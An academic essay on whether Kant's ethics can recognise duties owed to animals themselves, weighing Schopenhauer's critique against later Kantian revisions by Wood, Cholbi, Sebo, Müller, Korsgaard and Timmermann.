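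He also says that European languages hide what we share with animals. German has separate verbs for eating, *essen* for people and *fressen* for animals, and separate words for an animal's pregnancy, death and corpse. He blames priests for this, and for the English habit of calling a dog "it". His history is wrong here too. *Fressen* once meant simply to eat up, and was used of people as well as animals. The Saxons went on speaking Old English for centuries after they became Christians, and its word for a dog was masculine, so they called a dog "he".

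The etymology is bad, but a word such as "thing" can still make it easier to overlook a horse's pain, and Kant's readers may have read more into the word than he meant. His argument, however, does not rely on the word.

### Does the kind man think of himself?

A defender of Kant can answer the charge that he treats animals only as practice by separating why we have a duty from what we think about when we fulfil it. A carter who looked at his limping horse and thought only about his own character would not be exercising sympathy, because he would not be feeling it. He can train his sympathy only by attending to the horse. Kant also says we should visit sickrooms to cultivate sympathy, and nobody concludes that he regarded the sick as dummies to practise on.

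Schopenhauer needs the same distinction. If the man who pities a horse and the horse itself are ultimately one being, a critic could call compassion a roundabout kind of selfishness. Schopenhauer could fairly reply that the compassionate man is not thinking about metaphysics and feels the pain as the horse's. Kant could then reply in the same way.

This defence works as long as the carter still feels something. But the grieving man in the *Groundwork* helps others without feeling anything for them. When he helps a neighbour, he is still thinking about the neighbour, whom he has a duty to help. It is less clear what he can be thinking when he spares a horse only out of duty.

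Schopenhauer's thought experiment in §19 helps here, although he designed it for another purpose. Caius and Titus each plan to murder a rival in love, with no risk of discovery, and each decides against it. The reader may give Caius any reason moral philosophers have proposed, including Kant's reason that he would have treated his rival merely as a means. Titus says that when he began to prepare the murder, he saw clearly what was going to happen to the other man, and pity overcame him. Schopenhauer asks which of the two is better, and expects us to choose Titus.

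This argument is not very strong when applied to murder, because Caius's Kantian reason is also about the rival and what he is entitled to. It is stronger if the intended victim is a horse. Titus can give the same answer as before, but Caius can no longer say that the victim is not a mere means, because for Kant a horse is one. He has to say that beating it would have weakened a disposition that is useful in his dealings with people, so only Titus's reason is about the horse.

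A Kantian can reply that Caius need not go through any of this and can simply think "I must not be cruel to it", since what a duty requires does not depend on whom he owes it to. Most decent people probably think this way most of the time. But if somebody asks Caius why he must not be cruel to the horse, his answer has to be about himself rather than the horse.

### Is compassion too uneven to build on?

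Kant's supporters can also reply that compassion is a poor foundation for morality. Pessis sets out Kant's reasons. Feelings come and go unpredictably, and nobody can feel them on command, so a duty to feel them on a particular occasion would be absurd. In the lectures, Kant warns that a very generous man may want everything he does to be a kindness, and neglect what he strictly owes. Compassion can also lead us to do wrong. Barbara Herman imagines someone who sees a stranger struggling at night with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum, kindly helps him carry it away, and so may be helping a thief.

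Schopenhauer's own examples show how uneven compassion for animals is. The English hunter never shot at monkeys again, but Schopenhauer does not say that he gave up hunting. People feel compassion more readily for a monkey, whose face resembles ours, or an elephant calf, which can put its trunk around a man's legs, than for an eel.

Schopenhauer saw this difficulty. He concedes that cheating the treasury troubles us less than cheating a poor man, because nobody can pity a treasury. But he says compassion need not arise each time we act, since it would often come too late. A good person learns once how much suffering injustice causes, and from then on makes it a rule to harm no one. Schopenhauer compares such principles to the gall bladder, which stores what the liver produces until the body needs it. Pessis thinks this corrects the caricature of him as an enemy of reason. A rule against harming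 anyone would protect the eel as well as the monkey.

Schopenhauer has more trouble explaining why anyone should keep to the rule on a day when he feels no compassion. As Pessis explains, he thinks philosophy can describe and explain moral conduct but can't prescribe it. He also believes that each person's character is fixed for life, so laws and sermons can change what people do but not what they want. He admired the English for prosecuting brutal carters, and he can say that such men lack compassion, but he can't say that they ought to become better men.

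Schopenhauer's belief in fixed character also explains why he found it absurd to practice compassion on animals. If people cannot acquire compassion, they cannot develop it by being kind to a dog. He would have read Hogarth's engravings as the story of a boy revealing the cruelty already in his character, whereas Kant saw a boy becoming worse through his cruel acts. The research on violent offenders somewhat favors Schopenhauer's view, but it does not show that character never changes.

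So Kant can tell the carter what he ought to do, which is an advantage. But the argument from unevenness also counts against Kant's own treatment of animals. He does not leave the protection of people to our feelings. The moral law forbids me to cheat a man I find repulsive as firmly as it forbids me to cheat a friend. Kant has no such law to protect animals for their own sake, only the argument from sympathy. A cook who skins a live eel may never have felt anything for eels, and then it is difficult to say what feeling he is dulling. Pessis compares compassion in Kant's ethics to a crutch, which helps us but which we must be able to walk without, and Kant has nothing else to rely on in the case of animals. Anyone who thinks compassion too unreliable to protect people has a reason to want something firmer for animals as well.

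Pessis concludes that compassion is necessary but not sufficient for ethics. Calling it necessary seems too strong, at least for a single person, since the grieving man acts well without it. But it does seem insufficient, and this applies to Kant's account of animals as much as to Schopenhauer.

### Hoff and Nelson

The example of the kindly man who secretly burns stray dogs comes from *Kant's Invidious Humanism* (1983), an article by the American philosopher Christina Hoff. She relies on our judgement that his act is terrible because of what it does to the dogs, even if he never becomes any less kind to people. Like the story of Caius and Titus, the example appeals to what the reader already thinks.

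A Kantian can reply that Kant predicted people would judge this way, and called the mistake an amphiboly. If he is right, people would make this judgement whether or not we owe dogs anything, so it cannot settle the question. But predicting a judgement does not show that it is mistaken. To show that, Kant needs his definition of a duty to someone, and Hoff's readers have no reason to accept that definition if it conflicts with something they are much surer of. Her appeal does not refute Kant, but it should trouble him, because he claimed only to be setting out what ordinary people already believe.

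Leonard Nelson (1882–1927), who taught philosophy in Göttingen and considered himself Kant's heir, attacked the definition. In his *System of Ethics*, which his pupils published after his death, he distinguishes having duties from having rights, which he thinks Kant failed to separate. A being needs reason to have duties, because it must be able to understand them, but to have rights it needs only interests that others can injure. A baby has rights long before it has duties, and Nelson sees no reason to deny rights to a horse. His moral law forbids any action to which I could not consent if the interests of everyone it affects were also my own. A man who flogs an exhausted horse to arrive on time fails this test, because he could not consent to the flogging if the horse's interest in avoiding it were also his own.

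Kant did not simply overlook the distinction. He thought that only a will could bind me, and Nelson replaces the will with interests without proving that interests can bind me too. Nelson's test assumes that the horse is among those whose interests count, which Kant denies. To support this assumption, Nelson asks whether we would agree to let a far stronger and more intelligent being use us as mere means. Nelson thinks we obviously would not. A Kantian could agree, but say that we would refuse as persons, which a horse is not.

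Even so, Nelson's objection improves on Schopenhauer's, because it does not depend on feeling. In Nelson's test, the eel's interest in not being skinned alive counts whether or not the cook pities it. The test also determines what the cook ought to do. So pointing out the faults of an ethics of compassion does not answer the complaint that Kant leaves out the animal.

Schopenhauer was wrong about much of Kant's view. Kant did not permit cruelty to animals, ask the carter to think about his own character while tending his horse, or take his doctrine from Judaism. Kant's explanation of why cruelty is wrong also depends on the horse's pain, because without it sympathy would have nothing to respond to. But Schopenhauer was right that the pain matters in this explanation only for what ignoring it does to the person. A Kantian who wants to keep the doctrine has to argue that this is no objection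 to it.

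## What does a being lack if duties concern it but are not owed to it?

A Kantian can reply to Schopenhauer that it makes no difference to a horse whether its owner owes good treatment to the horse or to himself. We can test this claim by considering people, because we sometimes owe one person a duty that concerns another.

The simplest case is Müller's babysitter, who has promised the parents to look after their child. The parents can let her go early, however much the child wants another story, and they can complain and refuse to pay her if she sleeps through the evening. The child has no say in either decision. Timmermann, who uses a similar case, warns that it fits animals imperfectly, since the carer chose to take on the duty and the child can grow into a person to whom others owe duties directly. Most of us would add that the babysitter owes the child something regardless of her promise,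 because slapping the child would wrong it. So the example works only for duties that come from her promise, such as reading the story.

Lying, which Kant treats as a breach of a duty to oneself (6:429), is a closer comparison. Timmermann points to Kant's example of a murderer who comes to the door and asks where your friend is hiding. The murderer has no right to the truth, but Kant thinks you still owe it to yourself to be truthful. In *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, Michael Thompson gives a milder example, in which someone lies in answer to an unjustly intrusive question. The liar may be ashamed, but he hasn't wronged the questioner, who is "the occasion, not the victim" of his fall.

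Kant's horse is like the questioner who is lied to, in that a duty concerns it but is not owed to it. The questioner loses very little by this, because the liar still owes him many other duties, such as not hitting him or stealing his coat. The horse is owed no duties at all and is only ever the occasion for them.

### Complaint, consent and apology

In *Bipolar Obligation*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall (2013) describes what a person can do when someone owes her a duty. If someone makes her a promise, she can insist that he keep it or release him from it. If he breaks it, she can demand an apology, and only she can forgive him. Darwall calls this her *individual* authority. Other people can blame the promise-breaker too, but they do so with a *representative* authority that every member of the moral community shares, including the promise-breaker himself.

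Darwall compares this with the law. If a careless builder damages your house, you decide whether to sue him, and the state can't do it for you. If he robs you, the state decides whether to prosecute, even if you would rather drop the matter. Thompson notes that a criminal verdict describes the offender and not a relation between two people, so "rare birds or old buildings" could take the victim's place. Kant's ban on cruelty looks more like criminal law than a lawsuit, since anyone can condemn a man who beats his horse but no one can complain on the horse's behalf.

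A being that is owed no duties also lacks the power to consent. Darwall adapts a thought experiment by Joel Feinberg, who imagined a society without rights. People there might think it wrong to step on a woman's foot unless she doesn't mind, but her not minding would be just a fact to take into account, like whether the floor is slippery. In our society she can also give or refuse permission, and her permission changes what others may do. For Kant, an animal's likes and dislikes can only be facts to take into account.

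An apology needs someone to receive it. Darwall says that a victim who finds a sincere confession in the offender's diary has not found an apology, because he never addressed it to her. A man who has beaten his horse can be sorry in the same private way, but on Kant's view he has nobody to apologise to except himself.

Compensation is different because it can help a being that doesn't understand it. If a careless driver injures a child, the damages belong to the child, though an adult manages the money, whereas damages for an injured horse go to its owner. *Neglecting Others and Making It Up to Them* argues that paying for damage is not the main point of the duty to correct a wrong. It holds that we wrong someone by ignoring the strict limits that her moral agency places on what we may do. On this account nobody could wrong a horse, but it is hard to see how anybody could wrong a newborn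 either.

A defender of Kant can reasonably reply to most of this that a horse can't release anyone from a promise, accept an apology or forgive, so Kant deprives it of nothing by denying it these powers.

But a baby can't use these powers either, and adults use some of them on its behalf. In the United States, according to Korsgaard's *The Claims of Animals and the Needs of Strangers*, nobody can sue in an animal's own name to enforce the welfare laws that protect it. A person can sue only by claiming some interest of her own in their enforcement. So if a farmer breaks these laws where no outsider has a stake, and the authorities do nothing, nobody can take him to court. The animals would benefit from a guardian who could sue, although they would never know it. Darwall himself says that nothing in the concept rules out obligations *to* small children and animals, and not merely with respect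 to them.

### Whose good is the reason?

Philosophers disagree about what it is to owe a duty to someone, and the two best-known accounts differ on what the horse lacks. Both are theories of rights, but they apply here because if I owe you a duty, you have a right against me that I fulfil it.

The *will theory* holds that a right gives its holder control over some part of other people's conduct. Kant's definition of a duty to someone, as constraint by that being's will, is similar. If the will theory is correct, we can't owe a horse anything, and the defender's reply is nearly complete, because the horse couldn't use the control it lacks.

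The *interest theory*, which Thompson takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, holds that someone has a right if an aspect of her well-being is a sufficient reason for holding another person to be under a duty. A baby can have rights on this theory. To wrong someone is to go against an interest of hers that grounds the duty. A babysitter who has to read a story because she promised the parents doesn't owe it to the child, even if the parents had the child's pleasure in mind. If the only reason a man may not beat his horse is what the beating does to him, then the horse's pain isn't the reason for his duty. The horse lacks an interest that grounds the duty, and this has nothing to do with its abilities.

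Thompson doubts that the interest theory fully explains what it is to wrong someone, because saying that one person's interest is the reason for another's duty already connects the two in the special way the theory was supposed to explain. This may be right, but the point about the horse depends only on the difference between a duty that exists for the horse's sake and one that doesn't.

He also reports an objection to John Rawls, who argued that promising is a useful practice and that anyone who has benefited from it ought, in fairness, to do his part by keeping his promises. But a promise-breaker is unfair to everyone in the practice, so fairness doesn't explain why the person he promised has a special complaint. The same test gives a strange result for Kant's account of cruelty, on which cruelty wrongs the cruel person in a way it wrongs nobody else.

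Thompson thinks Kant's word "amphiboly" refers to a confusion between doing wrong and wronging someone. That doesn't quite fit, because Kant holds that every duty is owed to somebody, and he accuses people only of mistaking whom they owe it to. A Kantian who gives up this premise, as Wood does, can say that cruelty is wrong without saying that the cruel man wrongs himself. *Does it matter whether we do wrong?* (2015) argues instead that we should stop asking whether acts are wrong and ask only whom, if anyone, they wrong. If we did that and still denied that anyone can wrong a horse, the only thing left to say against the cruel man would be Kant's claim that he wrongs himself.

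Korsgaard distinguishes two senses of owing a duty to someone. We can owe it to a person as an authority who helped make the law, or to a being whom the law protects and gives a claim. In *Korsgaard's Duties towards Animals*, Müller (2022) objects that the second sense is only what Kant called a duty with regard to a being. Müller is right about Kant's terms, since Kant would not count such a duty as owed to the animal. But "with regard to" then covers both a law that protects horses because their pain matters and one that protects them because hurting them coarsens people. For Kant, duties regarding horses rest only on the second reason.

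### Can duties to others require the same conduct?

Lara Denis, Barbara Herman, and Arthur Ripstein and Sergio Tenenbaum defend Kant by replying that what a duty requires doesn't depend on whom we owe it to. A man might have to stay sober because he promised his wife or because he owes it to himself, and either way he must not get drunk. Kant's defenders add that duties to oneself are strict. In one respect they protect a third party better than a promise does. Parents can release a babysitter from her promise to look after their child, but on Kant's view nobody can release himself from a duty to himself.

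Müller accepts that the same act can fall under either kind of duty, but he denies that our duties as a whole would stay the same. If we can owe duties only to persons, a duty can concern any other being only so far as that being has some relation to a person. So limiting whom we can owe duties to also limits what our duties can require.

The babysitter's promise to the parents could cover everything a child might need, but it covers only what they ask for. If they care only that the house is quiet when they get home, she keeps her word even if she puts a frightened child to bed and shuts the door. The parents' wishes usually match the child's needs because most parents love their children. In Kant's account, the match between our duties and animals' needs depends on human sympathy, and Müller's table of cases showed that the good of our capacities can diverge from the good of the animals.

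Making a duty strict doesn't remove this limit, because a strict duty protects a being only if what the duty requires is good for that being. Suppose the parents have said that the child must have nothing to eat after seven, and the child wakes up hungry at nine. The more strictly the babysitter follows her instructions, the worse it is for the child.

Müller also denies that duties to oneself outweigh other duties. He thinks Kant ranks them highly in the lectures because morality presupposes them, since someone who doesn't care at all about his own moral standing can't observe duties to others either. It doesn't follow that each particular duty to oneself has priority. In Müller's example, a beautiful piece of wild land gives its owner a chance to develop her sense of beauty, but crops grown on it would save someone from starving. She should obviously plant the crops. Like his argument about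 animal experiments, this example works better against the duty to develop a useful feeling than against the ban on destroying one.

The more serious difficulty concerns what can count against a duty. Thompson imagines that you could save five patients by killing a woman called Sylvia for her organs. Saving them is a very good reason to want the organs, but you would still wrong her. Korsgaard likewise describes a right as a claim that holds however good other people's reasons for overriding it would otherwise be. Not every duty we owe to someone is that firm, but if we owe someone a duty, her good counts when we decide, even if other reasons outweigh it. Kant, as Camenzind stresses, doesn't weigh an animal's interests against human interests at all.

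A being that is owed a duty also depends less on what sort of person we are. David Hume imagined a species of rational creatures too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they would keep their possessions only by our permission. Kant would reject this, because rational creatures are persons however weak they are. On his view, a horse is better off than Hume's creatures in one way, since its owner can't cancel his duty when it becomes inconvenient. But the horse is protected only because hurting it damages its owner's character, whereas a woman who is owed a debt has a claim to it whether or not cheating her would corrupt her debtor.

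### A promise to a dying friend

Ruth is dying, and she asks her friend Paul to keep her old horse on grass for the rest of its life. He promises. The horse is not a party to the promise, because it can't accept or refuse one. If Paul has duties only to people, he owes it to Ruth to keep his word and to himself not to be cruel. If he can also owe duties to the horse, they come from the horse's own interests, and perhaps from the fact that it now depends on him, rather than from the promise.

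On an ordinary day, someone watching Paul carry water and call the vet when the horse goes lame could not tell which account he believes.

Suppose that a week before she dies, Ruth tells him to forget his promise and have the horse shot. If he has duties only to people, the promise no longer binds him. He has no debt of gratitude either, since the horse worked for Ruth and not for him, so he may have it killed as long as it doesn't suffer. If he also owes something to the horse, Ruth can't release him from that. If he owes it some regard for its life, and not only freedom from pain, he needs a better reason to have it killed than his own convenience.

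If Ruth dies without changing her mind, the horse is in some ways safer, because the only person who could have released Paul is gone. Kant thought people can wrong the dead, for instance by slandering them (6:295), so he could say Paul would still wrong Ruth by selling the horse for meat. But she can't complain, and if Paul has duties only to people, nobody can complain in the horse's name.

Then one winter the price of hay triples, and Paul can't afford both hay and heating for his daughter's room. If he has duties only to people, he has to compare what he owes his daughter with what he owes Ruth. He may well conclude that Ruth would have told him to put the child first. The promise then gives him no further reason to help the horse, though he may still pity it. If he also owes something to the horse, its hunger still counts after he decides to heat the room, and he has to do the next best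 thing for it, such as asking a neighbour with spare pasture to take it in.

A Kantian can fairly say that a man with healthy sympathy would go to the neighbour anyway, and that Kant tells Paul to keep his sympathy healthy. But a worried father may feel very little sympathy in January. The horse would be just as hungry, and on Kant's account its hunger counts only through his sympathy.

The case that most favours Kant's defenders is the one in which Paul moves the horse, after the winter, to a stable fifty miles away. If the stable neglects it and he never visits, he sees no suffering and doesn't harden himself, so Kant's argument from sympathy gives him little reason to act. His promise to Ruth still requires him to visit, check the horse's feet and complain to the stable, because she cared about how the horse fared and not about his character. A duty that he owes only to a person can therefore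 require everything the horse needs.

Another horse stands in the next stall. It is just as old and lame and needs the same things, but its last owner, unlike the first horse's, sold it without asking anyone to promise anything. If Paul, its new owner and the stable hands have duties only to people, nobody has to check on it for its own sake.

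## Can a Kantian hold that we owe duties to animals themselves?

If Kant is right, nobody owes anything to the horse in the next stall, and many philosophers who otherwise accept his ethics want to avoid that conclusion. Most of them accept that horses and hens are not rational, but reject one of the claims that led Kant to his view:

- Respecting rational nature always means respecting a person.
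- Everything except a good will is good only in relation to a good will.
- Only a being with a rational nature has moral standing of its own.
- A duty to a being is constraint by that being's will.
- An animal's pain is not in itself a reason to do anything.

### Respecting reason where there is no person

The Formula of Humanity refers to humanity *in a person*, whether oneself or someone else. Wood calls the idea behind this wording the *personification principle*. On this principle, we can respect rational nature only by respecting someone who has it, so every duty is a duty to a person.

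Wood rejects the principle because of small children and people with severe mental impairments. They can't set ends according to reason, so they are not persons in Kant's technical sense, but hardly anyone thinks we may use them as we like. He concludes that we should respect rational nature "in the abstract", including "fragments of it or necessary conditions of it", wherever we find them. A horse has some of these, since it has desires and can suffer.

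*The problem of the Kantian line*, a paper on how Kantians should treat beings who are not persons, objects that dropping the principle achieves nothing by itself, because "persons" already covers every being with a rational nature. Respecting a whole also doesn't commit us to respecting its parts, just as someone who reveres Stradivari's violins need not revere maple. And if we had to respect every necessary condition of reason, we would have to respect oxygen too. The paper admits that Wood could avoid this last problem by limiting his claim to mental capacities such as the ability to suffer.

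Its main objection is that Wood deals with only half the problem. Kant's line also determines who can do wrong, so if it excluded everyone under 18, teenagers would do nothing wrong by using adults for target practice. This is a difficulty for a theory about children but not for one about animals, because nobody thinks that a horse that kicks its groom has broken a duty.

Timmermann's better objection is that the link between reason and its animal conditions is accidental. Kant thinks that God or an angel could reason without hunger or pain, and he says that rational beings would gladly be free of their inclinations (4:428). Human reason depends on food and some freedom from pain, so a Kantian has grounds to look after these needs in people. But a horse's needs don't support a capacity to reason, so it is hard to see why respect for reason should extend to its hunger.

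Wood's proposal also doesn't quite establish duties *to* animals. Timmermann takes it to allow duties regarding animals that are not duties to anyone in particular. A man who beat his horse would then do wrong because of something about the horse, which is more than Kant grants, but he might still wrong nobody. Kant would also have to give up the principle that we owe every duty to somebody.

Onora O'Neill replied to Wood in the second paper of Wood and O'Neill. *The problem of the Kantian line* counts her as Wood's ally, but in her own summary she says that Kant's argument for the unconditional value of rational natures can't readily be extended to all animals. She thinks Kant's indirect duties provide for animals' welfare but don't give them rights. Kant argues that I necessarily think of my own existence as an end in itself, and that every other rational being thinks of its existence in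 this way on the same rational ground (4:429). A horse has no thoughts about the worth of its existence, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Wood's appeal to fragments of reason doesn't help, because a creature with a fragment of reason doesn't have a fragment of this thought. Wood therefore needs a new argument for the worth of fragments. The cases of children and people with dementia give us a reason to want that argument, but they don't supply it.

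### Goods that do not depend on a good will

Cholbi keeps Kant's view of the worth of reason but changes his theory of value. At the start of the *Groundwork*, Kant says that only a good will is good without qualification, and that courage, wealth, health and even happiness are good only when a good will accompanies them. Courage, for example, makes a villain more dangerous. Kant took everything to be either unconditionally good or good only on this condition, so he had to put animals and their welfare in the second group.

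Cholbi thinks animal welfare has no relation to the good will. A cheetah that hunts gazelles and defends its territory is doing well as a cheetah, and nobody's good or bad will makes its life go any better or worse for it. He compares asking how the two are related to asking whether Paris is north or south of the Moon's Sea of Tranquility.

Cholbi supports this with Kant's own treatment of happiness. Although happiness is only conditionally good, we want it for its own sake, and its value doesn't come from its usefulness for something else. Kant distrusts it because living among other people corrupts our desires and makes us envious, greedy and fond of power. Animals have no rational will to corrupt, so Cholbi describes their welfare as human happiness that cannot be corrupted. He concludes that animal welfare is worth choosing for its own sake, which makes it an end in itself, and that we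 have a direct duty to promote it.

The duty to promote animal welfare is weaker than our duties to people. Kant distinguishes between things with a *price*, which can be replaced by something of equal value, and beings with *dignity*, which cannot be replaced. Cholbi holds that animal welfare has a price. Our duty to promote it is imperfect, like the duty to help other people, but we have no perfect duties to animals limiting how we promote it. We may therefore sterilise stray cats, or control the numbers of a prey species, if animals are better off on the whole. Cholbi would not require us to be vegetarians, though he objects to raising animals in miserable conditions. A hiker may shoot a hungry bear that is attacking a child if nothing else will stop it, because the child's rational will has dignity and the bear's welfare does not.

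The bear example works only if the child is old enough to have the capacities that give a rational will its dignity. A two-year-old doesn't have them yet, so Cholbi needs an account of children like the one Wood tried to give.

Critics might also say that if we may trade one animal's welfare for another's, we owe nothing to either. Cholbi rightly answers that a duty we may override is still a duty to somebody. He then argues that if we have a direct duty to promote animal welfare, we must owe it to the animals, because breaking it could wrong nobody else. But for Kant it could wrong the person who breaks it, and Wood thinks that a breach need not wrong anyone. So Cholbi has shown at most that we should care about animal welfare for its own sake.

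Cholbi may not have shown even this. He admits that his only positive argument that animal welfare gives rise to duties is that moral agents ought to respond appropriately to what is good. Kant thought instead that something is good because reason approves of it. If the goodness of a cheetah's life binds me only because I happen to care about it, then I have only a preference, and no duty to the cheetah. Cholbi replies that to avoid moral scepticism Kantians need only say that *some* values come from rational agents. He allows that the goodness of animal welfare may depend on there being rational agents to value things, even if it isn't good for those agents.

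That concession is a problem for Cholbi. Kant says that without human beings the whole of creation would be a mere wasteland (5:442). Timmermann agrees with the philosopher Berys Gaut that this is wrong, because we shouldn't be indifferent between a world in which all life is destroyed and one in which animals survive us. A cheetah that starved after the last human being died would suffer as much as one that starved today. Cholbi would do better to withdraw the concession and say that the cheetah's suffering is bad whether or not anyone exists to value its life. But then he has to accept that reason discovers some of our duties rather than making them, which is a large change to Kant's system.

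### Are our own bodies ends in themselves?

Sebo (2005), in *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Moral Duties to Animals*, argues that Kant's view fails to protect even human beings. If rational nature is the only end in itself, the Formula of Humanity protects only our reason and whatever it needs to work. A surgeon would then have a direct duty not to anaesthetise a patient, since this switches off her reason, but only an indirect duty not to amputate her limbs against her will, since this leaves her reason intact.

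A Kantian might say that a person's arm matters because it belongs to the same body as her reason. Sebo answers that a dog doesn't gain moral standing by living in the same building as a person. He thinks the ban on assault must protect the victim's desire not to be hurt, which doesn't depend on reason and which animals share. On his view, reason lets us work out which desires we have to respect, but a being can have such desires without reason. He concludes that rational nature is enough for moral standing but not necessary. Kant could accept this by dropping just the word "only" from his claim that only rational beings are ends in themselves.

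Kant's defenders have a good answer to the example of the arm. The amputation is wrong because it happens against the woman's will. The Formula of Humanity protects people from being used for purposes they don't share, as well as from damage to their reason. A thief who takes her coat doesn't impair her reason either, but he still wrongs her. Her arm also differs from a dog that lives in her building, because she acts with her arm.

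Sebo's argument works better for pain than for limbs. Torturing a woman is surely wrong partly because it hurts her, and not just because she didn't agree to it. If her pain is a reason against torturing her, a Kantian has to explain why the same pain in a horse is no reason against torturing the horse.

### Binding oneself to an animal

Kant's argument at 6:442 depends on defining a duty to a being as constraint by that being's will, and Müller gives up this definition. *Kantianism for Animals* distinguishes the question of who deserves esteem for acting morally from the question of whose good we have to care about, which Kant's readers tend to conflate. Only a being that can follow the moral law can earn moral esteem, but it doesn't follow that we should be concerned only for such beings.

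According to Müller, Kant derives our duties to others from the happiness of others, an end he requires everyone to adopt, and not from the Formula of Humanity. Kant argues that each of us wants others to help us when we are in need. We can will this only as a principle for everyone, so we must make the happiness of others our end too (6:393). Müller understands happiness in terms of pleasure and pain, so he counts any being that can feel them among the "others" but leaves out animals that feel nothing.

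A horse has no will that can bind us, so a Kantian who thinks we owe duties to horses themselves needs a different account of what it is to owe a duty to someone. On one such account, a duty's authority always comes from the agent's own reason, even when the agent owes the duty to another person. Kant gives this account some support when he says that I can recognise an obligation to others only by binding myself. If my own reason binds me, the being I owe the duty to doesn't need to have reason.

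This is the simplest of the revisions, because it removes the one premise that excluded animals. But it also changes our duties to people. A lender can cancel a debt by saying so, even if she would be happier to have the money. Kant can easily explain this, because he thinks the borrower's duty is constraint by her will. If the duty instead comes from the borrower's reason and his concern for her happiness, it is much less clear why her saying so should end it. Müller argues that consent, forgiveness and apology don't need the kind of authority over us that Darwall describes, and in his acknowledgements he apologises to his cat for tripping over him. An owner can be sorry and treat the cat better afterwards, but a person can also refuse the apology, and Müller needs to explain what that refusal does.

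Korsgaard tries to show that we owe duties to animals while keeping the authority that people have over one another. She argues that when we pursue our own good, we claim that others should respect it, and that much of this good, such as freedom from pain, is good for us because we are animals. She concludes that this claim commits us to respecting the good of other animals too.

Müller charges that Korsgaard's duties "towards" animals are only Kant's duties with regard to animals, renamed. The same charge could be made against him, since on his account a horse doesn't bind anyone either. He can answer that on his account nobody else binds us, so duties to horses and duties to people have the same form, whereas Korsgaard gives people an authority that horses lack. This answer is consistent, but a defender of Kant could still complain that it puts horses and people on the same level by denying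 people that authority. Even so, the horse now has everything it could use, since its own good is the reason for the duty, and Paul would have to check on the horse in the next stall for the horse's sake.

### Who are the others?

Müller's derivation and part of Sebo's case assume that the "others" whose happiness we must promote include animals, but Kant writes "other human beings" (6:388). Sebo points out that Kant means natural happiness here, the enjoyment of what nature gives us, and that animals can have this too.

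Barbara Herman, whose account of helping others Sebo borrows, thinks this duty doesn't extend to animals because they can't take my ends as their own. She says that angels have no duty to help us, because they need no help themselves. Sebo imagines angels who do have needs, and argues that they would have to help us even if they never needed *our* help, because they would want help from somebody. On his view, the duty rests on the value we place on help in general, not on the hope of getting something back. We are in the same position toward animals as those angels would be toward us, so we have to help animals even though they can't return the favour.

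Sebo is right that Kant's duty to help doesn't depend on reciprocity, since it covers people who could never repay us. But that doesn't show that the duty extends to animals. When I am ill and want help, I could will that everyone help those in need, or only that everyone help *persons* in need. Both principles cover me, but the second leaves out a horse in need.

Timmermann offers a way to choose between these principles by considering how the Golden Rule might apply to animals. If we ask only whether an animal would be happy with its treatment, a vet could never give it a painful injection. He thinks we should probably imagine making provisions for being reduced to our own animality, as a woman who expects to develop severe dementia might when she writes instructions for her nurses. She would reject the principle that protects only persons, because it would not protect her once her dementia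 was severe.

She could still choose a principle that protected only persons and former persons, but that would misdescribe what she wants. She asks the nurses to be gentle because rough handling will hurt, not because she once understood promises, and the same reason applies to a horse. To exclude the horse, Kant would have to say that her pain matters because she is or was a rational being, and that equal pain in a creature that had never reasoned would not matter. He can say this without contradiction, but it is the claim the revisers dispute, and he has no separate argument for it. A defender of Kant can reply that the revisers haven't proved their principle either, and have only shown that it better explains why she cares about her own pain.

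### Pain that counts, in a duty to oneself

Timmermann's conclusion is more cautious than Müller's. He compares twisting a dog's tail with stepping on someone's toe. He thinks the two are not morally equivalent in all respects, even if they hurt equally, but that pain inflicted on purpose has direct moral weight in both cases. He doesn't say that we owe it to the dog to leave its tail alone. The duty could still be one to oneself, as truthfulness is for Kant.

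An animal's pain can be a reason for the duty even if we owe the duty to ourselves. This answers Wood's kitten example, because the kitten's pain would count against tormenting it even if tormenting it made us kinder. But it means giving up Kant's claim that we would have no duty to spare animals if hurting them did us no moral harm. Kant's other arguments still cover cases without pain. Timmermann thinks that if killing a faithful old dog painlessly is ungrateful, it may be ungrateful only by analogy with people.

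He raises a problem for his own view and leaves it open. Kant thinks the state may force people only to respect one another's freedom, not to fulfil their duties to themselves. If we owe it to ourselves not to be cruel, it is hard to justify the police stopping a man from beating his own horse. Kant's original view has the same problem. Müller's view seems better able to solve it, but he derives our duties to animals from the duty to promote the happiness of others, which Kant doesn't allow the state to enforce either.

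Timmermann also asks us to imagine animals that can think about the world but can't decide what to do, and so only watch their own actions. Kant's criterion gives them the same standing as a crystal, because they have no will that can follow the moral law. But it's hard to believe that we may treat them as mere means when they would understand what we were doing to them. If we may not, then a being's standing doesn't depend on its ability to follow the moral law, and a Kantian who admits this has less reason to exclude beings that can feel but not think.

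### A lesser standing for animals

Some Kantians give animals a lower moral status than persons. *Artificial Persons* (2026), a paper on the moral status of AI systems, attributes this view to John Rawls. For Rawls, a person has two moral powers, a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good. Animals have neither, so we don't have to justify our institutions to them, but on the paper's reading of Rawls, their interests still give them legitimate claims on our compassion and humanity.

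Rawls did not work out what these claims require, and he worried about the same division among human beings. *The problem of the Kantian line* quotes his remark that we obviously have duties to all people, however severe their disabilities. He added that if his theory of justice could not be extended to guide us in those cases, we might have to reject it rather than supplement it.

According to *The Ark of Ends* (2025), an essay on Robert Hanna's *Not All Animals Are Equal*, Hanna thinks any animal can be brought into Kant's kingdom of ends as an "associate member" with a permanent right to life. This goes further than Cholbi, who allows us to kill animals for food if we do it painlessly. But if an animal has this right only once somebody has brought it in, its protection depends on people's choices, as the first horse's depended on Paul's promise to Ruth.

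### The case for changing nothing

Lara Denis gave the fullest defence of Kant's original view in 2000. That view has two advantages over the revisions, whether or not it protects animals as well in practice as its defenders think.

One advantage of Kant's indirect account is that it covers more than animals. Revisions that rest on pain or welfare don't apply to things that feel nothing, whereas Kant also condemned the wanton destruction of plants and crystals. O'Neill adds that his indirect duties can cover species, habitats and biodiversity, which have no feelings and are not individuals. Svoboda notes in *Duties Regarding Nature* that environmental philosophers have mostly ignored Kant, probably because he restricts moral standing to rational beings. Svoboda thinks they gave up on him too soon, and bases an environmental ethics on our duties to improve our own character.

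A Kantian who holds that we owe duties to animals themselves can still use Kant's original argument to explain duties regarding plants and crystals. According to Timmermann, even Korsgaard considers that argument a plausible source of duties regarding plants. Someone can consistently think that she owes it to a horse not to beat it, and to herself not to smash crystals.

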